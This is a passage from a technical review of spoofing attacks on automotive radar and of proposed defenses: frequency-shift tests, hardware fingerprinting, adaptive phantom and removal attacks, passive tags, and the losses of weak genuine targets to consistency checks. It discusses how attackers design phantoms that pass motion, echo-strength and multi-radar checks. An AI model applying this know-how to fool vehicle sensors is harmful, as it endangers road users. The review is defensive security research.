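With these thresholds, SCR reliably separated the device from real objects. The velocity test can't detect shifts near 10 kHz, because a radar with chirps 100 µs apart can't distinguish them from no shift. This matters little, since such a shift adds no velocity and only 2 cm of distance. Larger shifts should be easier to detect because they scramble the phases more thoroughly, but the device added at most 2.3 m of distance, so the experiments did not cover phantoms tens of metres from it.

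SCR worked up to 15 m. Beyond that, the device's signal was too weak for the CFAR detector to pick up, so there was no phantom to test. The range was limited because the device had no amplifier, and Qian and Pathak conclude that SCR can recognize such a device whenever the radar detects it. A stronger repeater at 50 m would test that conclusion.

When the radar or the objects moved, the gap between the peaks grew for real objects but stayed much the same for the device, so the velocity test needed a larger artificial shift to tell them apart. Real objects also lost more peak height in the distance test, though the difference from the device remained clear. In simulations, both tests were reliable if the phantom and a real object differed by more than 1 m/s or 10 cm.

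In the driving test, a car approached the device at no more than 15 mph (24 km/h), and detection began at about 10 m. Faster traffic could cause a problem that this test would have missed. With chirps 100 µs apart, Doppler velocities repeat every 19 m/s. A real car closing at 20 m/s has Doppler shifts of about 10.4 kHz in the lower half and 10.67 kHz in the upper half, which appear as 0.4 and 0.67 kHz. After rescaling, the peaks are more than 250 Hz apart, about fifty times the threshold, so the velocity test would flag the car as an attack. To prevent this, the radar would first have to resolve the velocity ambiguity, and the irregular chirps might help it do so.

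The velocity test also needs a wide bandwidth. The gap between the peaks is proportional to the bandwidth, so with 1 GHz instead of 4 GHz, an artificial shift of 0.5 kHz would separate the peaks by only about 3 Hz, which is below the threshold.

Together, the two tests took 604.9 ms per frame, including the first Fourier transform, while standard processing took 6.5 ms. SCR can therefore check only about 1.6 frames per second, and a car at 30 m/s travels 18 m between checks. The velocity test takes 90% of the time. The distance test alone would allow about 17 frames per second, so a designer could run it almost continuously and use the velocity test only on suspicious objects. The tests ran in MATLAB, and code written for a radar's processor might be faster.

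For comparison, Qian and Pathak ran the same radar with alternating slopes. This detected false distances just as reliably but halved the range of velocities the radar could measure, because chirps with the same slope came only half as often. Sending all chirps of one slope first and then all of the other preserved the velocity range but widened the velocity peaks. SCR matched a standard frame in both velocity range and peak width.

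SCR can't distinguish an attacker from a harmless device that uses the same technique. Researchers are developing road-sign tags that send data to cars by shifting the frequency of the cars' radar signals, and SCR flags these too. Qian and Pathak suggest that the car try to decode the signal and treat repeated failure as a possible attack.

### Traces of the attacker's hardware

Other tests check for flaws in the attacker's electronics and don't require the radar to change its signal. Sun and colleagues calculated the standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis of the received signal's magnitude and phase, where skewness and kurtosis describe the shape of a distribution. They used these statistics from 3,000 signals without an attack to train a one-class support vector machine, a model that learns the boundary of normal data. It detected 98.9% of 3,000 attacked signals.

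They call this fingerprinting, but a radar receives echoes from the whole scene along with the attacker's signal, so the statistics may change when a lorry drives past. The test set contained no normal signals, so the false alarm rate is unknown. They tested only their own transmitter, not a repeater.

In *False Target Detection in OFDM-based Joint RADAR-Communication Systems*, Argyriou (2023) looks for a frequency error instead. No two oscillators run at exactly the same frequency, so an attacker who decodes and resends a signal adds a small frequency offset. The method fits two models to the received data, one with only distance and velocity and one that also includes an offset, and tests which fits better. Argyriou tested it only in simulations of a radar that uses Wi-Fi signals rather than chirps. At an SNR of 9 dB, the detection rate was nearly 10% lower when the offset had to be estimated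 than when it was known. At 13 dB, the difference was small.

An offset looks much like a Doppler shift. The simulated radar evaluated ten symbols lasting about 32 µs in total, and an object at 10 m/s moves a third of a millimetre in that time. This is far too little to measure the velocity from the change in distance, so the test can probably find only offsets too large to be a plausible Doppler shift.

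An attacker can also remove the offset. Sun and colleagues calibrated it away in their attack, and Argyriou acknowledges that an attacker could track and correct it. He suggests that the radar add frequency changes that are hard to follow, which would turn the test into a challenge, but the simulations don't include this. A repeater may have no offset to correct, because the error cancels if the repeater uses the same oscillator to lower the signal's frequency for processing and to raise it again.

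### What passes every challenge

The table separates results from arguments. "Passes" means that the test doesn't detect the device.

| Test | Independent transmitter | Repeater that shifts frequency | Repeater that delays the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent intervals | Detected if it keeps sending (argued for radar) | Passes (argued) | Passes (argued) |
| Random phase or start frequency | Phantom breaks up (tested at 60 GHz) | Passes (argued) | Passes (argued) |
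| Random rising and falling chirps | Detected (77 GHz recordings combined in software) | Phantom changes distance (argued) | Passes (argued) |
| Alternating steepness | Detected if it uses the wrong slope (argued) | Detected (tested at 77 GHz) | Passes (argued) |
| SCR | Irregular timing breaks up the phantom (argued) | Detected (tested at 77 GHz) | Passes (argued) |

An ordinary reflector also passes every test, because its echo follows any change in the radar's signal. Qian and Pathak used a metal corner reflector as the genuine object in their driving test. If an attacker put the same reflector on the road as a decoy, SCR would correctly classify its echo as natural. A challenge can't expose an absorbing sheet that hides a car, because the sheet sends no false signal.

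A repeater must delay the signal by 200 ns to add 30 m to the phantom's apparent range. Qian and Pathak consider such delays extremely difficult to produce and leave this attack to future work. A constant delay is easier than a varying one, because the phantom then moves as the device does. To move independently, the phantom would need a delay that changes smoothly, in steps equivalent to a distance much smaller than the 3.9 mm wavelength.

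Some repeaters store the radar's signal digitally and send it back later. *Frequency-shifted FMCW method against DRFM spoofing attacks* describes a defense that divides each chirp into sections and shifts the frequency of each one. In *Frequency shifted ECCM method for FMCW radars against DRFM spoofing attacks*, Suna Yazar (2024) evaluated the method in three simulated scenarios, but not on a real radar. If the shifts change from chirp to chirp, a copy stored from an earlier chirp should have the wrong ones, but a copy returned within the same chirp would still match.

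However, an attacker can place a phantom nearer to the radar than the device only by knowing what the radar will send next or by using a frequency shift. A radar that combined unpredictable chirps with a test for artificial shifts could therefore, in principle, limit repeaters to creating phantoms farther away than themselves. Nobody has tested this combination, and a roadside device 10 m ahead could still create a phantom at 20 m.

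## Attacks designed to pass the checks

An attacker who knows which checks a radar uses can design a phantom to pass them. Published attacks pass several of the checks described so far, often only because their designers wanted a realistic phantom. Defense papers rarely test against attackers who adapt to the defense, so their reported detection rates may be too high.

### What a fair test requires

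A fair test gives the attacker full knowledge of the checks and their gates, and limits the attacker only by physics and equipment. The attacker then looks for the most harmful action that passes every check:

$$\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\; H(x(a)) \quad\text{subject to}\quad r_i(x(a)) \le g_i \;\text{ for every check } i$$

Here $a$ is an action, such as sending a signal or placing an object, and $\mathcal{A}$ contains all the actions that the attacker's equipment allows. The action produces the measurements $x(a)$, which cause harm $H$, for example by making the car brake. Each check $i$ accepts a disagreement $r_i$ up to its gate $g_i$. The radar may keep secret its random choices, such as the phase of the next chirp, because an attacker can't learn them from the design.

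The attacker has to optimize against the whole system, including any filter in front of the neural network, using only signals or objects that could exist on a road.

Dorje, Madden and colleagues (2026) offer a good model for such a test in *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks*. They study scanners like those that screen airport passengers. Their attacker knows the scanner's positions, timing and signals, but has limited transmission power. Software traces the attack signal's effect through every processing step to the finished image, and adjusts the signal until the image shows what the attacker wants. The researchers recorded real signals with two radar boards working at 76–81 GHz but combined them in software, because inexpensive boards can't synchronize precisely enough for a live attack.

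The defenses described in earlier sections meet only parts of this standard:

| Defense | Attacker in the test | How the attack reached the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Czerkawski and colleagues) | Knew the defended network and recomputed the attack for it | Digital changes to recordings |
| Path check with histogram (Fang and colleagues) | Knew the limits and used the worst attack that passes them | Simulated position sensors |
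| Birth test for lidar (You and colleagues) | Knew the detector, but added objects to single frames only | False objects inserted in software |
| Random rising and falling chirps (Toker and Alsweiss) | Could not identify a chirp's slope in time | 77 GHz recordings combined in software |
| SCR (Qian and Pathak) | Used many frequency shifts, but no true delay | By radio at 77 GHz |

None of these tests includes an attacker who both optimizes against the defense and uses a real radio signal. Fang and colleagues come closest to testing the optimization, and Qian and Pathak come closest to using a real signal. Testing attackers who optimize against the defense matters because the path check alone protected the system only against attackers who didn't know about it.

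*Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (2025) likewise argues that lidar filters for isolated points, loose clusters and impossible distances stop only naive attacks. An adaptive attacker can arrange false points in the outline of a real object and keep them consistent over time.

### Phantoms with consistent motion

Komissarov and Wool produced phantoms whose distance and velocity were consistent with each other in two scenarios, an emergency stop and a sudden acceleration. They ran each scenario 15 times, using 15 m cables to connect the attacker to the victim radar rather than testing on a road. The radar operated at 1 GHz with a bandwidth of 28 MHz, and the attacker knew its settings.

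That bandwidth gives a coarse range resolution of 5.4 m. If each distance had an error of 1.5 m, ten measurements taken 0.25 s apart, as in the experiment, would need a three-sigma gate of about 2 m/s. The experiment therefore shows that the two velocities can agree roughly, but not that the phantom would pass the 0.73 m/s gate calculated earlier for a 77 GHz radar.

The attack also leaves a trace, because the attacker uses the first chirps of each frame to synchronize and sends the false signal only during the rest. Komissarov and Wool suggest that a radar could look for frames that start with a few weak chirps, but they add that fading or weather can also change the signal's strength.

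Vennam and colleagues tested their repeater, mmSpoof, over the air. In more than 400 measurements with the radar on a moving car, the median error was 1.8% for distance and 2.7% for velocity. If the attacker adds 10 m/s to the velocity, a 2.7% error is 0.27 m/s, well inside the 0.73 m/s gate.

A repeater that can set distance and velocity independently can still produce values that disagree. In the moving-car test, the repeater added a constant 30 m to the distance and 2 m/s to the velocity. The constant offset didn't change the range rate, so the Doppler velocity differed from the range rate by 2 m/s. If the radar's range error was 0.4 m, a check over twenty frames 0.05 s apart would catch this, because its gate would be about 1 m/s.

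Vennam and colleagues produced a false object with consistent motion in tests with a robot. While the robot carried the radar away from the repeater, from 20 to 35 m, the radar measured an object approaching at the same speed. In another run, the object appeared to stand still. The attacker has to know the radar's true distance and speed. In the experiment, these came from the robot's programmed route, but on a road the attacker would need another sensor to measure them.

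The repeater also matched echo strength to the false distance. From 35 m away, it imitated objects at 25, 15 and 5 m with increasing gain. By the fourth-power law, the 5 m phantom needs 34 dB more than the unaltered signal. The device can supply this because each of its two antenna arrays has more than 30 dB of adjustable gain.

But mmSpoof cannot change the bearing, and Vennam and colleagues expect their 24 GHz attack not to affect a 77 GHz radar on the same car. They acknowledge that the attack fails if the radar changes its settings faster than the attacker can estimate them, for example by using a new slope for every chirp. SCR should recognize mmSpoof too, because mmSpoof shifts the signal's frequency, although the SCR experiments used a weaker device.

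### Attacking a radar with unknown settings

Hunt and colleagues developed MadRadar, an independent transmitter that needs no prior knowledge of the victim radar's settings. It can add phantoms, hide real objects, or do both at once to make an object seem to move. The accuracy quoted earlier comes from simulations of full-bandwidth radars, in which 90% of phantoms were within 1.09 m and 0.12 m/s of the intended values. The physical prototype worked at 1.5 GHz with a range resolution of about 6 m, and 90% of its phantoms were within 9.67 m and 1.80 m/s. Hunt and colleagues attribute the prototype's larger errors mainly to its hardware, and a simulation with the same settings gave similar distance errors.

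In a test, the attacker's car drove away from the victim's at 13 m/s while the victim followed at 4.5 m/s. The victim's radar lost the attacker's true position and reported a car approaching from 100 m away. It found the real car again only when the attack ended. MadRadar doesn't falsify bearing either, so the phantom appeared in the attacker's direction.

In one experiment, Hunt and colleagues defended the victim radar by starting each frame at a slightly random time, with a standard deviation of 1 µs. An error of 1 µs moves a phantom by 150 m, so the original attack could no longer place phantoms accurately. They then adapted MadRadar to recognize the randomization and switch to a removal attack that covers about 1,000 m of distance and 200 m/s of velocity. The radar lost the real target again. Counting only phantoms would therefore have made random timing look like a successful defense.

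### Imitating the whole measurement

Most radar attacks falsify a few quantities, such as distance and velocity. Kortz and colleagues distinguish three levels of success. At the lowest level, the system reaches the conclusion the attacker wants. At the next, the features it extracts also match those of a real event, and at the highest, the raw measurements match too. A check on Doppler velocity uses features, so a phantom with the right features passes it even if the raw signal looks odd. A phantom whose raw measurements match those of a real event passes every check that uses only those measurements.

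The metasurface, the panel of switched reflectors described earlier, reached the highest level in some laboratory tests. The attack was less accurate when the attacker had to estimate the victim's signal with a separate antenna. In that case, a classifier trained on genuine recordings assigned 58% of the copies to the intended activity, compared with 20% by chance.

For car radar, Vennam and colleagues suggest that high-resolution imaging could expose phantoms, because a single device doesn't reproduce the shape of a car. Dorje and colleagues weaken the more general idea that high resolution is itself a defense. They attacked ten image reconstruction methods and could conceal or alter the target with moderate power. To their surprise, deep learning methods were more robust than classical ones.

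Their scanner isn't much like a car radar, though. It builds an image of a target 23 cm away by moving across 25 cm, which can take hours. A car radar has to form its image in a fraction of a second while everything moves, and the attacker would have to keep up. These experiments don't show whether a transmitter on the road could imitate the shape of a car.

### Checks and attackers' capabilities

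The table compares the checks with what these attacks have achieved. "Not shown" means no attack discussed here has demonstrated the capability against a car radar.

| Check | Status | Evidence or missing capability |
|---|---|---|
| Doppler velocity against range rate | Satisfied already | Komissarov and Wool over cables; Vennam and colleagues by radio at 24 GHz |
| Smooth motion over many frames | Satisfied already | The same experiments, with distances and velocities that follow a planned course |
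| Echo strength that fits the distance | Satisfied with extra equipment | Adjustable gain, demonstrated by Vennam and colleagues |
| Natural fluctuation of a car's echo | Not shown | The signal would have to vary like echoes from many reflecting points |
| Bearing in the victim's lane | Satisfied with extra equipment | A vehicle in that lane, or several devices; Hunt and colleagues cite an earlier demonstration of a false bearing |
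| Same position from two separated radars | Not shown away from the device | Each radar would have to measure a different false direction |
| Same object in two frequency bands | Not shown | A second device and coordination between the two |
| Random phase or start frequency | Satisfied by repeaters in theory | The returned signal keeps the radar's own changes |
| Random frame timing | Not shown for phantoms | Hunt and colleagues could still hide a real target |
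| Test for artificial frequency shifts | Not shown | A repeater with a true, smoothly adjustable delay |
| Resemblance to normal recordings | Not shown | Kortz and colleagues achieved it for Wi-Fi sensing in a static room |

Comparing Doppler velocity with range rate is the easiest check to run on existing sensors, but it is also the one attackers have satisfied most often. Even so, the constant-offset test shows that a capable device can produce a contradiction. The unbeaten checks mostly need a second radar, access to the raw signal or a new waveform, and some may be unbeaten only because nobody has tried to defeat them.

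### Combining the checks

Checks that stop almost all randomly chosen phantoms can still fail against an adaptive attacker, who designs phantoms to pass them. Suppose three independent checks each catch 90% of random phantoms and discard 1% of genuine objects. Only one random phantom in a thousand passes all three, but a phantom that imitates a genuine object perfectly passes all three 97% of the time.

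Combining checks also helps by restricting what the phantom can do. The attacker's equipment must be able to produce a phantom that passes every check and is still dangerous. *Security by Design Issues in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that attackers who know how two measurements relate can often pass a check that compares them, but that this often requires attacking several sensors at once.

For example, an attacker's car could stay 20 m ahead of a victim that has two radars 1.5 m apart, each with a bearing error of 0.5°. The phantom starts at the attacker's position and brakes at 5 m/s², with matching distance, velocity and echo strength. It takes 1.6 s for the phantom positions measured by the two radars to differ by more than the gate. By then the phantom is 13 m from the victim and closing at 8 m/s, leaving 1.6 s until the apparent collision, so the victim has probably braked already.

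With a bearing error of 0.1°, the check rejects the phantom after 0.8 s, when the phantom appears to be 18 m away and closing at 4 m/s, more than four seconds from collision. If the second radar is precise enough, it removes the phantom before an emergency stop seems necessary, though it doesn't make phantoms impossible.

Slow drift is harder to detect because each step is small enough to pass the tracker's gate easily. Suppose cruise control holds a gap of 30 m to the attacker's car. The attacker hides the real echo and returns a false one that appears farther away than the car, with the difference growing at 0.5 m/s, or 2.5 cm per frame. The cruise control keeps the measured distance at 30 m, so the true gap shrinks by 0.5 m every second.

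If the attacker changes only the distance, the Doppler velocity disagrees with the range rate by 0.5 m/s. Most ten-frame tests would accept this mismatch, but a twenty-frame test with a gate of 0.38 m/s would usually reject it. If the attacker also adjusts the Doppler velocity, the false echo passes both this comparison and the cumulative test.

Two radars can still limit the total displacement. In this example, with a 1.5 m baseline and a bearing error of 0.5°, they reject the false echo when the true gap has shrunk to 17 m, after about 26 s. With an error of 0.1°, they reject it at 26 m. Drifting the echo slowly doesn't help the attacker, because the comparison depends on the echo's distance from the device, not on how fast it got there.

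A repeater with constant gain would also raise the inferred radar cross-section by almost 10 dB before the gap reached 17 m. Such a rise over half a minute may look suspicious, but the attacker can avoid it by reducing the gain. Hiding the real echo for that long is probably the hardest part of the attack, because a car radar would otherwise report both objects once they are a range cell apart.

### Real objects obey the laws of motion

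Attackers who use physical objects don't need to calculate a plausible path, because a reflector attached to a car moves with it. The measurements are genuine, so they pass the motion checks, but the network misinterprets them.

In *TileMask*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2023) hid a parked car from a deep radar model by attaching two small metal-faced objects disguised as advertising signs. They drove a radar-equipped vehicle towards the car from 20 m away to 2 m, ten times in each of four settings. With the objects attached, the model detected the car in 7% of frames, down from 95% without them, and never from more than 8 m away. Similar objects hidden in a backpack concealed a person in 95% of frames.

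The attack also worked on other cars and networks, though less reliably. The same signs hid a different sedan in 88% of frames, but in a simulation they hid an SUV in only 38%. Objects designed for one network hid the car from three others in 50–72% of simulated frames, so an attacker can hide a car without knowing the exact network.

This attack does more harm when the tracker needs several detections to confirm an object. Between 8 and 2 m, the network still detected the car in 20% of frames. If frames were independent, a given set of four frames would contain at least three detections only 2.7% of the time. The confirmation rule that removes brief phantoms would therefore also discard most of the remaining detections of the real car.

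Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *MetaWave*, used passive tags to change what a radar measures before the data reaches any network. They report success rates of 97% for false distances, 96% for false angles and 91% for false speeds. In staged scenes, tags hid a rock in 88% of cases and a pedestrian in 89%, and a tag hanging from a drone created an obstacle in front of the radar in 95%. Chen and colleagues also tested the hardware fingerprint that Sun and colleagues proposed. It did little better than guessing, because the tags return the radar's own signal.

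The best reply to this objection is that other defenses can detect such objects, which physical checks were never meant to do. Zhu and colleagues retrained the network to rely less on the few parts of a car that return the most important echoes. In simulation, this cut the average attack success rate from 92% to 34%. Three other networks still missed the car in 30–46% of frames after similar training. Zhu and colleagues consider 34% still dangerous, but the improvement could make the car much easier to track. If the network detects the car in 66% of frames, about 58% of four-frame sets contain at least three detections, again assuming independent frames. Their description doesn't make clear whether they redesigned the objects for the retrained network, so an adaptive attacker might do better.

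A car could also run a conventional detector alongside the network, since the tiles change the pattern of the other car's echo without removing it. The software could treat a persistent object that the network can't classify as an obstacle, but it would then have to avoid braking for every metal plate or bridge that returns a strong echo.

Attacks that use passive objects can also produce measurements that conflict with the laws of motion. The tags in MetaWave changed the measured speed by a median of 2.5 m/s. If the measured distance kept following the real object, the range rate would differ from the Doppler velocity by more than three times the 0.73 m/s gate. Chen and colleagues didn't test for this mismatch.

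Their attack also depends on preparation. When they placed tags from experience instead of using their simulator, fewer than 5% of attempts succeeded. *A Survey on Reconfigurable Intelligent Surfaces Towards Practical Deployments* (2025) notes that such attacks often need a scene-specific design, careful placement and knowledge of the radar's settings. Zhu and colleagues add that the absorbing material in MetaWave works only between 18 and 40 GHz, well below the 77 GHz of current car radars.

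The drone scene is a special case because there is a real object ahead of the car, so reporting it isn't a physical error. The classifier or a camera has to identify the object as small and light.

### Removal attacks leave no detection to check

If an attacker hides a pedestrian from the start, consistency checks have no detection to inspect. Adding checks can't help, and each new one may discard more real objects.

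The defender can instead ask whether the radar would have detected an object if one were there. For a CFAR threshold of $\tau$ times the noise estimate $\hat\mu$, and leaving aside processing gain, the radar equation gives the smallest radar cross-section that the radar can detect at distance $R$:

$$\sigma_{min}(R) = \frac{(4\pi)^3R^4\,\tau\hat\mu}{P_tG^2\lambda^2}$$

If interference raises the noise estimate by 15 dB, the smallest radar cross-section the radar can detect at a given range also rises by 15 dB. A radar that could normally detect a −20 dBsm object at 50 m would then detect only objects of at least −5 dBsm at that range, and would miss an average adult. The software could mark that area as unseen instead of empty, and the car could slow down. The radar would still miss the pedestrian, but the car wouldn't assume the road was clear because nothing was detected.

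Such a test should detect the broad removal attack by Hunt and colleagues, since the attack disturbs a large part of the range-Doppler map. Their narrower attack adds clutter around one target, and this clutter may look like ordinary traffic. They say the narrower attack can't be detected in the time-domain signal, which radars usually check for interference, but they did not test a detector that monitors the noise estimate.

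Attacks that rely on interference also become less effective as the radar gets closer to the target. In simulations with the attacker 75 m away, hiding the target became much less effective once it was within about 25 m, where its echo was as strong as the attack. Even if the attacking device is on the hidden car, the car's echo gains 6 dB on the device's signal each time the distance halves, provided the device transmits at constant power. A car that first detects the target at 25 m and brakes immediately at 8 m/s² can stop in time only if it is traveling at 72 km/h or less.

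A better noise estimate can defeat some removal attacks. *Practical Reflection Manipulation on mmWave-Based Physical Intrusion Detection* (Akinwale, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses moving reflectors to hide intruders from a 61 GHz security radar. The reflectors raise the detection threshold around the intruder and around one another, so the radar may report none of them. The attack hid a small robot in 44% of frames outdoors and 34% in a corridor. It hid a person in 15% of frames, or 39% when the person also wore absorbing foam.

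These rates are too low to defeat a tracker reliably. A frame counts as a success only if the radar detects no moving object, so the radar still detected something in 56% of the outdoor frames with the robot. By the earlier calculation, a three-out-of-four rule would confirm an object visible in half the frames after 0.22 s on average at this radar's 40 frames per second.

Akinwale and colleagues found that the attack's success rate also depended on the radar's resolution, ranging from 0 to 46% across the tested settings. They also tested other ways of estimating noise. Using the median of the surrounding cells instead of their average nearly eliminated the attack, because a few bright reflectors hardly change the median. They warn that a better arrangement of reflectors might disturb enough cells to shift the median, so the median detector has not yet been tested against an adaptive attacker.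 Hunt and colleagues likewise expect that MadRadar could be extended to other CFAR detectors, but leave the demonstration to future work.

An absorbing cover is harder to notice because it doesn't raise the noise. In principle, it could still block echoes from a wall or guard rail behind it, leaving a gap in the background that no object explains. A check for such gaps would need a reliable map of the background, and faint or badly angled surfaces also produce gaps when there is no attack. None of the studies discussed here tested such a check.

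A camera or lidar could detect the hidden object directly, but Zhu and colleagues point out that attackers can also fool those sensors, and that fog may leave radar as the only useful one. The fusion software must also accept obstacles that the camera detects but the radar misses.

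## Genuine weak targets lost to the filters

Pedestrians, cyclists, distant motorcycles and partly hidden objects return weak echoes, which can fail a consistency check for the same reasons as a badly made phantom. A false rejection rate averaged over all traffic is a poor measure of how often these targets are rejected, because strong echoes from nearby cars can dominate the average.

### Why weak targets look like attacks

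An adult's RCS is about 16 dB below that of a typical car, so an adult at 20 m returns about as much power as a car at 50 m. A 6 dBsm motorcycle at 100 m returns as much as an adult at 50 m. An adult partly hidden behind a parked car returns even less.

| What the radar measures | Check that may reject it | Attack with the same symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Distance that scatters from frame to frame | Doppler velocity against range rate | A device that falsifies only distance or only velocity |
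| Detections in some frames only | Confirmation rule, birth test | A phantom that appears briefly |
| RCS too low for the predicted class | Echo strength | A repeater that doesn't adjust its gain |
| Detection by one radar only | Agreement between radars | A false signal aimed at one radar |
| A faint peak close to the noise | Learned anomaly score, tests that vary the chirps | A false signal that doesn't fit the radar's chirps |

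A pedestrian at the edge of a parked van can show all of these symptoms at once. That single weak echo would fail all five checks, which would look like overwhelming evidence of an attack.

Persistence tests are especially likely to reject weak targets, which seldom produce long runs of detections. Interference from other cars' radars makes such runs even rarer. Ghatak proposes that radars sharing a channel transmit in blocks of consecutive time slots instead of choosing each slot at random. This makes unbroken runs of detections more likely, so it could help a weak target pass the test without loosening the rule.

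### A fixed gate and a faint object

The 0.73 m/s gate for comparing Doppler velocity with range rate is three standard deviations wide for an object with a range error of 0.1 m, measured over ten frames. Suppose a faint object has a range error of 0.3 m. Receiver noise alone would rarely cause such a large error with 1 GHz of bandwidth, but swinging limbs, a neighbouring echo or a long-range mode with less bandwidth could. The standard deviation of the disagreement then rises from 0.24 to 0.67 m/s, and the fixed gate is only 1.09 standard deviations wide:

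$$P(r > 0.73) = 2\left[1-\Phi(1.09)\right] \approx 0.28$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. About 28% of genuine tracks fail, compared with 0.27% at the smaller range error. Over three separate ten-frame windows, more than 60% of these faint objects would fail at least once.

A gate of 2.0 m/s would again be three standard deviations wide for the faint object, but it would admit more phantoms. The table covers phantoms whose Doppler velocity and range rate truly differ by 1.1 m/s. "Strong" and "faint" mean range errors of 0.1 m and 0.3 m.

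| Gate | Genuine strong objects rejected | Genuine faint objects rejected | Strong phantoms caught | Faint phantoms caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 m/s for all | 0.27% | 28% | About 95% | 72% |
| 2.0 m/s for all | Almost none | 0.27% | Almost none | 9% |
| 0.73 m/s for strong, 2.0 m/s for faint | 0.27% | 0.27% | About 95% | 9% |

A gate that widens with the noise is the best of the three, but it gives attackers a reason to make their phantoms faint. With a velocity ambiguity of 25 m/s, about 16% of phantoms with random velocities pass the wider gate, compared with about 6% for the narrower one. A fainter phantom may drop out of some frames, and its inferred RCS falls. But a phantom car dimmed by 16 dB would have the RCS of a pedestrian, and the victim would probably brake for that too.

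Observing the object for longer helps without favouring the attacker. Over twenty frames, a three-sigma gate for the faint object is 0.76 m/s, almost as narrow as the ten-frame gate for the strong one. At 15 m/s, the vehicle travels 7.5 m in the extra half second. Missed frames do less harm here than in a persistence test, because the precision of the range rate depends heavily on the time between the first and last detections. Ten detections spread evenly over those twenty frames allow a gate of about 1.0 m/s, half the width needed for ten consecutive ones. Requiring ten consecutive detections therefore reduces precision and also excludes intermittent targets.

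### Losses in a chain of checks

If check $i$ rejects a share $p_i$ of genuine targets and the checks fail independently, a chain that deletes a target after any failure loses

$$P_{loss} = 1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$$

Five checks that each reject 1% lose $1-0.99^5$, or 4.9% of targets. At 5% each, they lose 22.6%.

The checks are unlikely to be independent, since a low SNR affects most of them. Whatever the dependence between them, the loss must lie within these bounds:

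$$\max_i p_i \;\le\; P_{loss} \;\le\; \min\Big(1,\sum_i p_i\Big)$$

Five checks that each reject 1% of targets can together lose anywhere from 1% of all targets, if they all reject the same ones, to 5%, if no two reject the same one. If each check rejects 5%, the total loss is between 5% and 25%.

A shared dependence on SNR usually moves the average towards the lower bound. But the loss is then concentrated in weak targets. Suppose that 10% of targets are faint and that the checks fail independently within each group:

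| | Each check rejects | Chain of five rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Strong targets | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Faint targets | 9.1% | 38% |
| All targets | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| | | |
| Strong targets | 1% | 4.9% |
| Faint targets | 41% | 93% |
| All targets | 5.0% | 13.7% |

Both averages are lower than in the independent case, but the first chain loses more than a third of faint targets and the second loses nearly all of them. An engineer who saw only the averages would think the dependence had made the system safer.

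The chain could instead delete a target only if it fails two checks. This would reduce the loss of faint targets from 38% to about 7% in the first example, but the loss in the second would still be 68%. It would also let an attacker's false target fail one check without being deleted. Classification errors, including any that adversarial training causes, add to these losses.

### When attacks are rare

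Even a very accurate detector can reject mostly genuine targets. If a share $\rho$ of detections comes from attackers, and a check catches a share $d$ of these but also rejects a share $f$ of genuine ones, then the genuine share of everything it rejects is

$$P(\text{genuine}\mid\text{rejected}) = \frac{f(1-\rho)}{f(1-\rho)+d\rho}$$

Chou, Shui and colleagues (2026) report recent figures for $f$ and $d$ in *Green Learning-Based Signal-Level Detection of RIS Spoofing Attacks in Vehicular ISAC Systems*. They simulated a 28 GHz roadside station that tracks a vehicle while a panel of switched reflectors falsifies its Doppler velocity. Their detector compresses the received echoes to a few features and classifies them with decision trees. It detected 99.09% of attacks and rejected 0.42% of legitimate samples.

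Half of the test samples were attacks. With the same error rates and fewer attacks, the result looks very different:

| Share of attacks | Genuine share of rejected samples |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 30% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 81% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% |

When fewer than about one in 240 samples is an attack, most rejected samples are genuine. Each sample covers 1.5 seconds, so a false rejection rate of 0.42% means about one false rejection every six minutes for each tracked vehicle. Chou and colleagues consider missed attacks particularly important, because a false alarm may only cause an unnecessary defensive action, while a missed attack lets false data reach later systems. But if a car deletes rejected detections, a false alarm could delete the detection of a real pedestrian.

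Natural clutter is common. In the RadarScenes recordings that Kopp and colleagues relabelled, it made up 62% of all detections that were either clutter or moving objects. Their best network had a precision of 93%, so a car can reasonably discard the individual detections it flags. An attack detector with similar error rates wouldn't justify discarding detections, because attacks are rarer and a larger share of its flags would be false.

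### Measured losses

Qian and Pathak tested how noise affects SCR, their test for artificial frequency shifts, by simulating a real object and an attacking device separately at different noise levels. At an SNR of 0 dB, the object and the device had indistinguishable SCR scores, and the CFAR detector could hardly detect either. Above 3 dB, both SCR and the CFAR detector became reliable.

By the radar equation, 3 dB corresponds to a 19% change in distance. An object that reaches 3 dB at 50 m would have 0 dB at 59 m, and a car approaching at 20 m/s crosses that zone in about half a second. SCR may therefore add few losses to those of the detector, provided it doesn't reject objects in the zone. Qian and Pathak suggest using the SNR of the peak to indicate how much to trust the result, so a designer could report a faint object as "undecided". However, the radar builds its final object list from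 all chirps, while each distance-test spectrum uses only half of them. The list therefore has 3 dB more SNR and could include an object that is too faint for the test.

Kopp and colleagues tested their clutter-detection networks on real traffic. The better one recognized 93.8% of detections from moving objects and the faster one 91.4%. They mislabeled the rest, about 6% and 9%, as either "clutter" or "stationary". On another dataset, the rule-based filter's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 44% for detections that weren't clearly clutter, compared with 86% for the better network.

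Losing 6% of genuine detections matters little for a car that returns five points. If the errors were independent, the filter would remove all five in fewer than one frame in a million. A distant pedestrian who returns a single point would disappear in 6% of frames, and probably more, because that point is harder to classify.

The way the training data were prepared may also cause weak targets to be lost. Kopp and colleagues accepted a detection as part of a moving object if it lay within 0.3 m in range and 2–4° in bearing of a point already labelled as that object. A real moving detection that was inaccurate enough to fall outside these limits would be labelled as clutter, which would teach the network to reject similar ones. Some earlier systems kept the number of points constant by removing those with the lowest RCS, which discards weak targets before the network can classify them. Kopp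 and colleagues avoid this by removing points only from older scans.

The CFAR threshold causes losses even earlier. *Airborne Drone Detection Using RADAR*, a bachelor's thesis by Marjanovic and Yaldız at Delft University of Technology, uses data from a stationary 24 GHz radar that observed a small drone whose GPS recorded its true position. The students compared several ways of estimating the noise around a cell. The "greatest-of" method averages the cells on each side and uses the larger average, while "smallest-of" uses the smaller one. The ordered-statistic method sorts the cells by strength and takes the value at a fixed rank.

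| CFAR method | Frames in which it found the drone | False detections per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest-of | 52% | 0.3 |
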